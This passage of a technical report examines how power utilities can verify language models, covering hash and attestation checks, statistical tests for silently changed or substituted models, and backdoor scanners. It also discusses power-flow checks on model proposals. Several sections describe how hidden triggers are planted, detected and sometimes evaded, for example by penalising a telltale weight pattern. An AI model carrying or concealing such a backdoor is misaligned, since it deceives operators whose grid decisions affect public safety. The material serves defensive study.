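An open-weight model on someone else's machines falls between these two. The host may stop the service or change how it runs the model, but the utility can take the same weights to another host or install them itself. A closed model in a dedicated cloud cannot be moved this way. When Anthropic disabled its models for every customer in June, keeping a utility's data separate from other customers' would not have kept the model running.

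A withdrawn model also fails more obviously than an altered one. When the service stops, staff see an error message and know they have to do the work themselves, while a model with a tampered file keeps giving plausible answers. If people can easily take over, as with outage reviews, a sudden stop is probably the less dangerous failure. A stop becomes more dangerous as staff lose practice, or when they have only 15 minutes to act.

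### How often such events happen

None of these events is known to have disturbed a power grid. This is only mildly reassuring, because the language models that operators are known to use mostly give advice, and people could have managed without them for a few weeks.

One event is also a poor basis for estimating how often such orders occur. Businesses had been able to rent language models for about six years when the government issued its June order. If such orders arrive at random and at a constant rate, one order in six years is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in 240 years to almost one a year. The rate has probably not been constant, since the government had less reason to restrict earlier, weaker models. Dubach similarly warns against using one unusual test with reduced safeguards to estimate how often agents will break into other companies.

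The known cases were hard to hide. Anthropic could not disable a model for all its customers in secret, and the agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions and set off the company's alarms. If someone quietly replaced one little-used model file, the incident might never appear in a case report, so counting published cases will tend to make withdrawals look more common than tampering.

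## Inspection: what a utility can check in each kind of model

Covert changes to a model may never appear in a case report, so the utility has to look for them itself. A utility that has the weights can check the file, calculate gradients and scan for backdoors. A customer of a closed model can only send text and study the answers, although recent statistical tests can reveal a surprising amount from those. Even with the weights, inspection is limited because backdoor scanners have worked mainly on small models with simple triggers, and developers of both kinds of model often keep their training data private.

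### Checking the file

A utility can most easily check that a downloaded file is the one the developer released. Staff use a program to calculate the file's hash, then compare it with the hash the developer published. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash.

This comparison works only if the utility has the right hash. An intruder who replaces a model in a repository may also be able to replace the hash beside it. The utility can get the hash from a second source, such as the developer's own website, or check a digital signature. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls the repository but doesn't have the secret key can't forge the signature. Not every developer signs its models, though.

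The check should cover the whole folder, because the configuration files also affect how the model behaves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against harmful code in model files, but such a scan will not find a backdoor in the weights.

A utility can repeat the hash check each time its server loads the model and record the result in its CIP-010 change process. This would reveal any edits an insider made to the weights after installation, unless the insider could also tamper with the check. A matching hash can't show whether the developer trained the model soundly.

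A customer of a closed model has no model file to check. The provider can check its own copy, but the customer has to trust what the provider reports.

### Checking that the same model is still answering

On the utility's own server, the hash is also mostly enough to check whether the model has changed. With a hosted model, the customer sees only a name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers typically offer fixed versions, and that customers rely on these versions so much that third parties hardly monitor them for changes.

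A hosted model's answers can get worse by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. If token A's score exceeds token B's by d, the model chooses A rather than B with probability

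1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose T is 0.01. When the scores are tied, the model chooses each token half the time. If a small change to the model raises A's score by 0.05, it chooses A 99.3% of the time, and a few repeated requests will show the difference. If A had been ahead by 2 from the start, the model would choose A almost every time both before and after the change, and the test would show nothing.

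To find suitable prompts, the customer sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 services from 34 providers. For most services, finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The test cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests and was about as accurate as tests that need more information.

Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* could detect a single step of further training from these probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares large samples of text from different dates, and suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories. This could suit small cooperatives, since one observatory could monitor a model for all of them.

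An alarm from one of these tests shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it affects outage reviews. New hardware at the provider could trigger an alarm. The sensible response is to repeat the tests the utility ran before it first used the model.

These methods may also miss it when a provider sends only certain requests to another model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Short random inputs would probably never have been rerouted, so a utility should include some of its own tasks in the test.

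### Catching a substitute

A utility that rents an open-weight model from a host faces another risk, because the host can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Here public weights help, since the utility can compare the answers with its own copy. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

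z = (S − E) / σ

S is the sum of the surprise at each token, which is high when the advertised model would have given that token a low probability. E is the total expected if that model had written the answer, and σ is the normal variation in that total. A z above 3 marks an answer as unusual.

Honest hosts choose different temperatures and other settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The test therefore first adjusts for a shift in the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain unusual. In audits of 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

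In another condition, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. A customer also cannot use the method on a closed model, because calculating the surprise requires the weights.

A provider could offer stronger proof through hardware attestation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) discusses this as a possible route to provable integrity. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement of what it has loaded. If that statement included a hash of the weights, a customer could check every day that the provider was still using the same weights, without seeing them. This is the closest a closed model could come to an ordinary hash check, but the provider has to adopt it.

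### What a clean test result means

Suppose a utility gives its outage-review tool 300 requests, chosen at random from the kind it will receive, and the tool makes no dangerous mistakes. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure. If a model passes all 300, the utility can therefore be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. More generally, n tests without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests.

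CAISO receives about 700 outage requests a day, so a tool that failed on 1% of them would fail about seven times a day. To show with the same confidence that the tool would fail less than once a year, CAISO would need about 770,000 tests without a failure. The 1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If the test requests all came from a mild spring, the result might not hold in a winter storm.

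Even a perfect result on random tests does not show how the tool will handle inputs that an adversary chooses. Suppose only one in a million possible notes makes the tool treat an urgent request as routine. The chance of finding such a note in 300 random tests is 0.03%, but an attacker who knows of one can send it whenever it is useful. Li and colleagues' assistants failed every crafted test despite passing all the plain ones.

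Testing with attacks is better, but a utility can't apply the same formula to the results. If 300 attacks fail, the utility learns how well the model resists that tester's methods, but another attacker may have better ones.

### Why Casper and colleagues want more than queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system whose inner workings are hidden. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule out others. Since nobody can try every input, auditors must guess which ones matter, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and adversarial inputs.

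Their other objections also apply to a utility's tests. An outsider can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a utility may credit the model with resistance that comes from a filter, which the provider might later change. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model's explanation of a decision often doesn't match how it reached that decision, so an assistant's account of why it ignored an alarm is poor evidence of the cause.

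With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also alter the model's internal numbers, which may expose failures that are hard to reach through text. If the model still behaves safely, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failed text attack. Auditors can train a copy a little further to see whether this restores harmful abilities that earlier training had only suppressed.

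Gradients are less clearly an advantage in testing language models than in testing image or forecasting models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-only methods are competitive and that people have found some of the most effective attacks by hand. But gradient searches often produce nonsensical-looking strings that human testers would be very unlikely to try. A utility with the weights can use gradient searches as well as these other methods.

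*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results show how the system would behave in practice. Black-box access also carries less risk than stronger forms of access. This view is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. Queries are also useful to a utility that has the weights, because studying the model alone does not show how the finished tool behaves with its prompt, documents and filters.

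### Scanning for a hidden trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published the best-known scanner for backdoors in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. When the scanner gives a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model often reproduces text from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different output settings and collects the strings that appear most often.

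The scanner then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to show three signs: attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger are low, the output becomes less random, and the output differs sharply from the usual answer. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

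The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as before. False alarms matter less than usual here because the scanner returns a suspected trigger that staff can test.

Suppose a utility thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. If the scanner finds 88% of such backdoors and this model passes, the chance falls to about 0.12%. The reduction makes this cheap test worthwhile, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the experiments.

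The altered alarm summariser described earlier would be harder to detect. The final step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner checks for a repeated phrase or insecure code, but the summariser leaves one line out of an otherwise normal summary. A utility would probably have to write its own test for missing alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K2 has about 70 times as many.

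Microsoft acknowledges that a customer of a closed model can't use the scanner, because it requires the model files. The provider could run the scanner, or a better tool, on its own model.

### Newer scanners

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe a method that doesn't rely on memorisation. In their own backdoored model, they had found only weak signs of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner needs. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal numbers on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones on which the two differ most.

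In one test, the trigger was a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one simply about Harry Potter showed the largest difference between the two models, which would have given a strong clue to an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor. A utility could similarly give both models groups of alarms from different types of equipment. If alarms from one type of transformer showed an unusually large difference, engineers would know to look for a trigger there.

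The clue depends on the trigger having a meaning, because an arbitrary string has no related prompts that would stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they say a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor. They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to hide the difference, but the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time. This result is encouraging, although they tested evasion on only one backdoor.

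The method is less informative about censorship in Chinese models. Prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China stood out clearly in Qwen2.5 but hardly at all in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Haselhorst and colleagues add that such a difference can't show whether the developer intended the behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding a backdoor's trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then ranks every token by how strongly the change affects it in the early layers. Some tokens rank high after any fine-tuning, so Khilar compares the ranking with those of several clean fine-tuned models. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152.

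The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. It initially flagged two of six clean models, but none after a correction for differences in their training. However, the main tests used models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and Khilar also defeated the method by penalising the telltale pattern during training. This hid the trigger every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. The method also needs a trustworthy original model for comparison. A backdoor planted in pre-training would be in both sets of weights, so subtracting one from the other would probably remove the evidence.

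Customers of closed models may eventually be able to check for backdoors using only prompts and answers. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, repeatedly fed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifted towards the text used in fine-tuning. They tried 20 opening prompts on each of six backdoored models. The backdoor appeared in only 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%), but it appeared at least once in five of the six models. There were also two false alarms.

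The test was fairly easy because each model had 11 kinds of backdoors and produced openly malicious text when triggered. A summary that left out an alarm would not look malicious. Hasan and Hossain tested only open-weight models, and a closed-model provider's filters might hide the signs of a backdoor or stop the conversation.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give a broader assessment in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which covers a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They conclude that analysing the weights is quick but much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger worked better in the programme's contests but took far more computing power. They consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's largest language models. They advise organisations with critical systems to combine several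 safeguards, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring while it runs.

Researchers have also found that models can develop weaknesses similar to backdoors without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. Detecting these weaknesses with a scanner is still useful. Nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely, so a utility that finds one should replace the model instead of trying to repair it.

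### What interpretability can contribute

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its output. In principle, it could provide evidence that a model doesn't have a particular kind of failure, which querying the model can't do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal computations, the model would be unlikely to adapt to them.

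This reasoning is harder to apply to the alarm summariser, because even a healthy model has to represent the transformer's label internally to include it in the summary. Finding the label there doesn't show that the model is compromised, so an engineer would have to find out how the model uses it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal numbers into simpler features. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off often failed to stop the switch. Other features, in the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, did affect the switch. An engineer could therefore find a reliable sign of a backdoor without finding the part of the model that controls it.

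*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) traced similar triggers to the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers in models of up to 24 billion parameters. Some of the components involved also help the models produce ordinary French and German, so removing them might impair the models' normal work.

In both studies the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding a trigger when they knew only the bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A utility that has just downloaded a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

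Monitoring the model while it works may be more practical. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes experiments in which simple classifiers detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, using the numbers it computed internally as it ran. Some of them worked without any examples of the trigger. They almost always scored misbehaviour higher than normal behaviour, but the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a real attacker's might look different. A utility could run such a classifier alongside an open-weight model, but only the provider could do so for a closed one.

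### Missing training records

A utility can't use any of these methods to find out what text a model was trained on. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about a model's data, methods and internal tests, which doesn't automatically come with the weights. A customer of a closed model may get some documents under its contract, but seldom the data.

A utility with access to a model's weights could test whether a particular document was probably in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that models tend to behave differently on text from their training, and that this difference is easier to detect for someone who can see the model's internal numbers. The utility would need to suspect a document before testing it, so the method can't produce a list of everything the model learned.

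The same property creates a risk for the utility. If engineers fine-tune a model on network diagrams or outage plans, the new weights may contain traces of them. Anyone who later receives those weights, including an outside tester, might be able to recover some of that material.

### Providers and outside auditors

Defenders of closed models can reply that being able to inspect a model helps only those who do it well. A large provider has the weights, the training data and specialists who study models full time. A rural cooperative may download an open-weight model and check only that it runs. The closed model may then be more thoroughly tested, even though its customers can't see inside it.

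The reply is good, but it depends on the provider doing the work and reporting the results honestly. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers mostly tested proprietary models themselves and disclosed their methods and results selectively. The provider also can't test the utility's private prompt and documents unless the utility shares them.

A utility with an open-weight model can use other people's tests as well as its own. Anyone can study a popular open-weight model and publish the results, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1. The utility can compare hashes to confirm that its file is the one the researchers tested. Published results are less useful for an obscure model, or one that the utility has trained further.

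Casper and colleagues also propose letting outside auditors examine a closed model in depth without taking the weights away. A provider could let auditors run their own analyses through an interface that returns the results but never the weights. Auditors could develop these analyses on a mock model before the provider runs them on the real one. For more flexible work, they could use a secure room at the provider's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, and with financial audits, in which contracts and law protect clients' secrets.

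Few utilities could demand an audit from a large AI company on their own, but a group of them, or a national laboratory acting for them, might be able to. The audit would apply only to the version the auditors saw, so customers would still need attestation or change tests to know whether they were using that version.

### Two government testbeds

American utilities can also test models on Mjölnir, a testbed the US Department of Energy introduced in April 2026 (*CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). Users upload AI models for energy operations, planning and grid management, then run attacks on them. The results estimate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how well it performs when something fails. A utility can run the same tests on different models to see which is more robust and by how much.

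Uploading a model presumably requires having its files. If so, a utility could submit an open-weight model but not a closed one. The department doesn't discuss this difference, but it includes technology vendors and AI companies among the intended users, so a utility could ask a closed model's provider to submit the model and share the results.

Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. The U.S. Department of Energy says that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, although an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker lets users vary each of these separately. For example, a utility could keep the same model and prompt, add a tool that dispatches crews, and measure whether injected instructions then do more harm.

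A utility can also use the testbed to make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. For example, it might increase the number of alarms an hour until its assistant misses an overloaded line. Knowing that the assistant fails at 600 alarms an hour would be more useful than knowing that it passes at 200, because a real disturbance may produce 1,000.

Tests like these only require sending text to the model and receiving its output, so they could in principle be run on a closed model through its provider's service. The department doesn't say whether Stormbreaker supports this. Neither announcement includes results for named models.

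### Checks by kind of model

| Check | Open-weight, on the utility's server | Open-weight, through a host | Closed, through the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the developer's file? | Yes, by hash or signature | Only if the host offers attestation | Only if the provider offers attestation |
| Has the model changed? | Yes, by hash | Statistical tests, including comparison with a local copy | Statistical tests against earlier answers |
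| How does it fail under attack? | Tests with gradients and queries | Both on a local copy, queries on the live service | Queries only |
| Does it hide a trigger? | Scanners, mainly proven on small models | Scanners on a local copy | Text-only tests, so far untried on closed models |
| Can someone monitor its internal computations? | Yes, experimentally | Only with the host's help | Only the provider |
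| What was in its training data? | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed | Often undisclosed |
| Can the utility upload it to Mjölnir? | Yes | Yes, from a downloaded copy | Probably not, but the provider could |

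## Verifying a model's output with power-system calculations

A utility can check some of a model's proposals even if it can't inspect the model. If a model recommends opening a line or changing a generator's output, ordinary engineering software can calculate the effect on the grid before anyone acts. The calculation needs only the proposal and the utility's own data, so it works for both open-weight and closed models, whether the proposal resulted from an injected note, a backdoor or an ordinary error. The check is most useful at the levels of authority where a model proposes or executes structured actions.

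*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) argues that reading a model's reasons is a poor substitute for this calculation. A plan to restore power after a fault can sound convincing but cut off the wrong feeder, and neither a person skimming the explanation nor a second language model is likely to notice. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of engineering task. A program scores each answer by recalculating its result and ignores the explanation.

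### A three-bus example

A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 80 MW, join buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 sends 90 MW to customers at bus 3. Bus 2 has no generator or customers.

Iowa State University's *The DC Power Flow Equations* derives a quick way to calculate how the power divides. The flow on a line from bus k to bus j is approximately

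flow = b × (θₖ − θⱼ)

where b is a constant for the line and θ is the phase angle at each bus, which measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of a reference. All power that enters bus 2 has to leave it again, so with identical lines θ₂ must be halfway between θ₁ and θ₃. The angle difference across the direct line is then twice the difference across each of the other two, and the direct line carries twice as much power. It carries 60 MW, and the path through bus 2 carries 30 MW.

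Now a model proposes opening line 1–2. The command has the correct format and names a real line, so software that checked only the format would accept it. But with line 1–2 open, the direct line must carry all 90 MW, which is 12.5% more than its rating, so the proposal fails verification.

The result depends on the state of the grid. If only 75 MW were flowing, the direct line could carry it all, and the same command would pass this test. It would still fail the N-1 criterion, because losing the direct line would then cut bus 3 off from the generator. If a standby generator at bus 3 could cover that loss, the command would pass both tests. The program therefore needs current data and has to test both the action and what could fail afterward.

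### What the simple calculation leaves out

The quick method, known as DC power flow, ignores line resistance and treats every voltage as normal. On high-voltage grids this is usually close enough for estimating line loads, since voltages typically stay within 5% of normal. It is also much faster than the full calculation, AC power flow. Iowa State University gives an example of testing 2,000 possible failures on a grid with 50,000 buses. One computer would need about 5.5 hours at 10 seconds per test, but 3.3 minutes at 0.1 seconds per test.

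DC power flow is fast, but it can't detect voltage problems. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) warns that a switching action that looks promising in the DC calculation may be infeasible in the AC one. For a single proposal, 10 seconds is a short delay, so a utility can use the DC calculation to discard bad proposals and then run the AC calculation on the rest.

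The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows why voltage matters, though no language model is known to have played a part in it. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to several factors that led generators to disconnect one after another because the voltage was too high. Shortly before, operators had taken agreed steps that successfully damped oscillations but also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. A check for overloaded lines alone would have shown an improvement. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid had passed all the operators' N-1 calculations that morning, so even a fuller check doesn't guarantee safety.

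Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, found that checking actions against a grid model blocks unsafe proposals only to the extent that the grid model is accurate. The checking program can also contain mistakes. Trashchenkov's trial of the benchmark on three agents exposed a bug that earlier checks had missed in one of the scoring programs. A task that every agent failed was a useful sign that the task or its scoring might be wrong.

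### Switching plans from a fine-tuned model

Chehade and Zhu (2026) combined a language model with checks of this kind in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*. They studied public safety power shutoffs, in which utilities turn off lines in dangerous weather to keep them from starting wildfires. This can overload the remaining lines, and operators can sometimes help by opening a few more. In the triangle, if line 1–2 were rated at only 20 MW and the direct line at 100 MW, opening line 1–2 would remove an overload.

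The simulated grid had 118 buses and 186 lines, and operators could open up to three lines beyond those already off. That allows roughly a million plans, so finding the best one can be slow, but testing a single plan is quick. The arrangement is attractive because the software only has to check a plan suggested by the language model.

Chehade and Zhu created 200 shutoff scenarios, some for training and some for testing, and had a conventional optimisation program find the best plan for each using the DC approximation. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, to imitate those plans. The model had to answer in a fixed format that named the lines to open, or state that no action was needed.

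In a second round of training, Chehade and Zhu had the model generate several plans for each scenario and used an AC calculation to score them by how far they moved voltages away from normal. They then used 440 pairs of better and worse plans to train the model to prefer the better plan in each pair.

Their software checks a plan in stages:

1. It confirms that the answer has the right format.
2. It confirms that the named lines are available and that there are no more than three.
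3. It tests whether the plan is feasible in the DC calculation.
4. It can also run the AC calculation to score the voltages.

The model can generate several plans, and the software keeps the best one that passes. If none passes, the software uses a default, such as doing nothing.

The model's plans failed the AC calculation in half of the scenarios before fine-tuning and in less than 10% afterwards. A plan failed if the calculation found no solution, either because the grid could not operate that way or because the numerical method failed. The high initial rate is unsurprising, since the model received a list of lines and their status but not the loads or ratings it would need to work out the flows.

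A small conventional neural network trained on the same plans had the lowest failure rate, although it occasionally chose expensive plans. The language model did better on voltage after its second round of training, but that comparison covers only scenarios in which all the trained models' plans passed the AC calculation. The voltage score also counts every deviation from normal, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer breaches of the limits. A utility that only wanted switching plans might not need a language model.

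If the checks reject every plan, the fallback is to do nothing, which during a shutoff may leave a line overloaded or customers without power. Rejecting a wrong plan is therefore an improvement only if an operator is ready to find a good one. Chehade and Zhu didn't test the model against attacks, so their failure rates cover only mistakes made without an attacker's interference.

### Grid-Mind and its solvers

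In *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026), the language model decides which calculations to run, rather than proposing a plan for software to check. The system assesses whether a new solar farm, battery or data centre could connect to the grid at a particular bus without causing problems. This planning work is done long before the equipment is switched on.

The language model reads an engineer's request and chooses among 11 tools, most of which run or inspect power-system calculations. The first calculation is an AC power flow, in which voltages must stay within 5% of normal and lines within their normal ratings. The second is an N-1 analysis, which uses the wider limits that apply in emergencies. By default, this stage rejects a project only if it causes new failures, but engineers can also have it reject projects that make existing failures materially worse. For solar farms, batteries and similar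 equipment, the system can also simulate the seconds after a fault and test whether the grid is strong enough at the bus where they connect.

A program called the violation inspector compares the power-flow and N-1 results with the limits. The calculations determine the decision to approve or reject, and the language model only explains it.

Engineers can also ask the tool for the largest project a bus could accept. It tries the middle of the possible range, discards the half that can't contain the limit, and repeats. Nine rounds narrow a 500 MW range to less than 1 MW.

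During development, someone asked for the maximum load at bus 14 of the test grid. The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the solver, which would have given the correct limit of 3.9 MW.

Shamseldein responded with three safeguards. The prompt forbids unsupported figures, a separate program recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the solver, and another program adds a warning to answers whose numbers don't seem to come from a calculation. In a later test with eight capacity questions, two DeepSeek models used the solver every time, even with the second and third safeguards turned off. The test therefore can't show how much those safeguards help, and Shamseldein doesn't present them as a guarantee.

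In the main test, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, for 42 of 50 requests (84%). It did worse on the 16 requests that already contained all the necessary information, getting 11 right, mostly because the system asked for details it didn't need. The closed model GPT-4o asked for unnecessary details on all eight of the complete requests it received and never ran the assessment. Eight requests are too few to say much about either model, and an unnecessary question is a fairly harmless failure.

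The 84% measures how often the system chose the right tool, not whether its engineering conclusions were correct. Shamseldein acknowledges that nobody has yet compared those conclusions with a utility's own studies of a large, realistic grid. Another set of tests included 24 "adversarial-like" requests, but these involved features such as unusual phrasing and demands for a particular format, so the results don't show how Grid-Mind would respond to an injected instruction.

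### Which steps need the weights

Neither study needed access to a model's weights. Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned their closed model through OpenAI's service and note that the same method works with models a utility runs itself. Shamseldein ran both the open-weight and the closed models through one hosted service and improved the system by adding lessons from its failures to the prompt instead of retraining a model.

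| Step | Closed model, through a hosted service | Open-weight model, on the utility's server |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an action or choose a calculation | Yes, but the grid description goes to the provider | Yes |
| Check the proposal by calculation | Yes, on the utility's own computers | Yes, on the utility's own computers |
| Generate several plans and keep the best | Yes, with a charge for each | Yes, if the hardware is fast enough |
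| Fine-tune on solved examples | Only if the provider offers it | Yes |
| Keep using the fine-tuned model | Only while the provider supports it | Yes |

The last two rows already apply to the switching study. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini and all its fine-tuned versions on January 14, 2027, after three months' notice. From January 6, even existing customers can no longer start new fine-tuning jobs themselves. Microsoft is keeping fine-tuned versions of the older GPT-4o available until March 31, 2027. A utility that had adopted Chehade and Zhu's method could reuse its training examples and checks but would have to train and test another model.

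Data can leave a utility even when the calculation runs on its premises. Grid-Mind's tools return voltages, violations and network details to the language model so that it can explain them. With a hosted model, those results would leave the utility, and Shamseldein says sensitive grid models must not. *Grid-Orch* (2026), a similar system for local distribution grids, is designed so that it can run entirely on a utility's own machines, partly because of the NERC CIP standards. Its language model can use the simulator only through 36 fixed tools and can't run its own code. This restriction would also work with a hosted model.

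In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) used the same hidden calculation to check the answers of three models they ran locally and the closed GPT-5.5. Each model had to find the 20 most dangerous of 1,035 possible double line failures on a small test grid, and could run exact calculations on only 80 of them. GPT-5.5 found and reported six of the 20 on average, and the best local model fewer than two. A simple rule that picked the most heavily loaded lines found about 10. Two of the local models were small, with 12 and 35 billion parameters, so their lower scores are weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

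GPT-5.5 ran a calculation for every failure it reported, but it missed most of the worst failures. A utility that recalculated only the reported cases would find nothing wrong. To find the missing cases, it would have to run its own full analysis, as Mylonas and colleagues did to score the models.

### What calculation cannot verify

Power-flow software cannot check a summary. If the altered alarm summariser described earlier leaves out the overheating transformer, a power-flow calculation may not reveal the problem, because a broken cooling fan can make a transformer overheat even under a normal load. An ordinary program could check that every urgent alarm appears in the summary by comparing it with the alarm list, without any power-system calculation.

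The order in which a model ranks alarms is just as hard to verify. A calculation can show that one line is closer to its limit than another, but not whether an operator should deal first with that line or with a substation that has stopped sending data. In an outage review, a model may overlook a sentence in the owner's note saying that a piece of equipment would take two days to restore. Calculating whether the grid would survive without that equipment wouldn't reveal the mistake.

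A feasible action also does not show that the model kept its data private, because an assistant could recommend a safe generator setting and include confidential network details in the same answer.

A feasible action can still serve the wrong purpose. Suppose 75 MW is flowing through the triangle, the standby generator is ready, and a crew is about to repair line 2–3. The model should propose opening that line, but it proposes opening line 1–2. The direct line would carry 75 MW in either case, so both commands pass the check. But if only line 1–2 is open, line 2–3 is still live from bus 3, and the crew could be killed. The error appears only when a person or another program compares the command with the work order.

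The same problem arises when operators have to shed load. Cutting 20 MW at a hospital relieves an overloaded line just as much as cutting 20 MW at a warehouse next door. Engineers can add a rule that protects the hospital, but they have to write it in advance, and they can't use power-flow equations to decide which customers it should protect.
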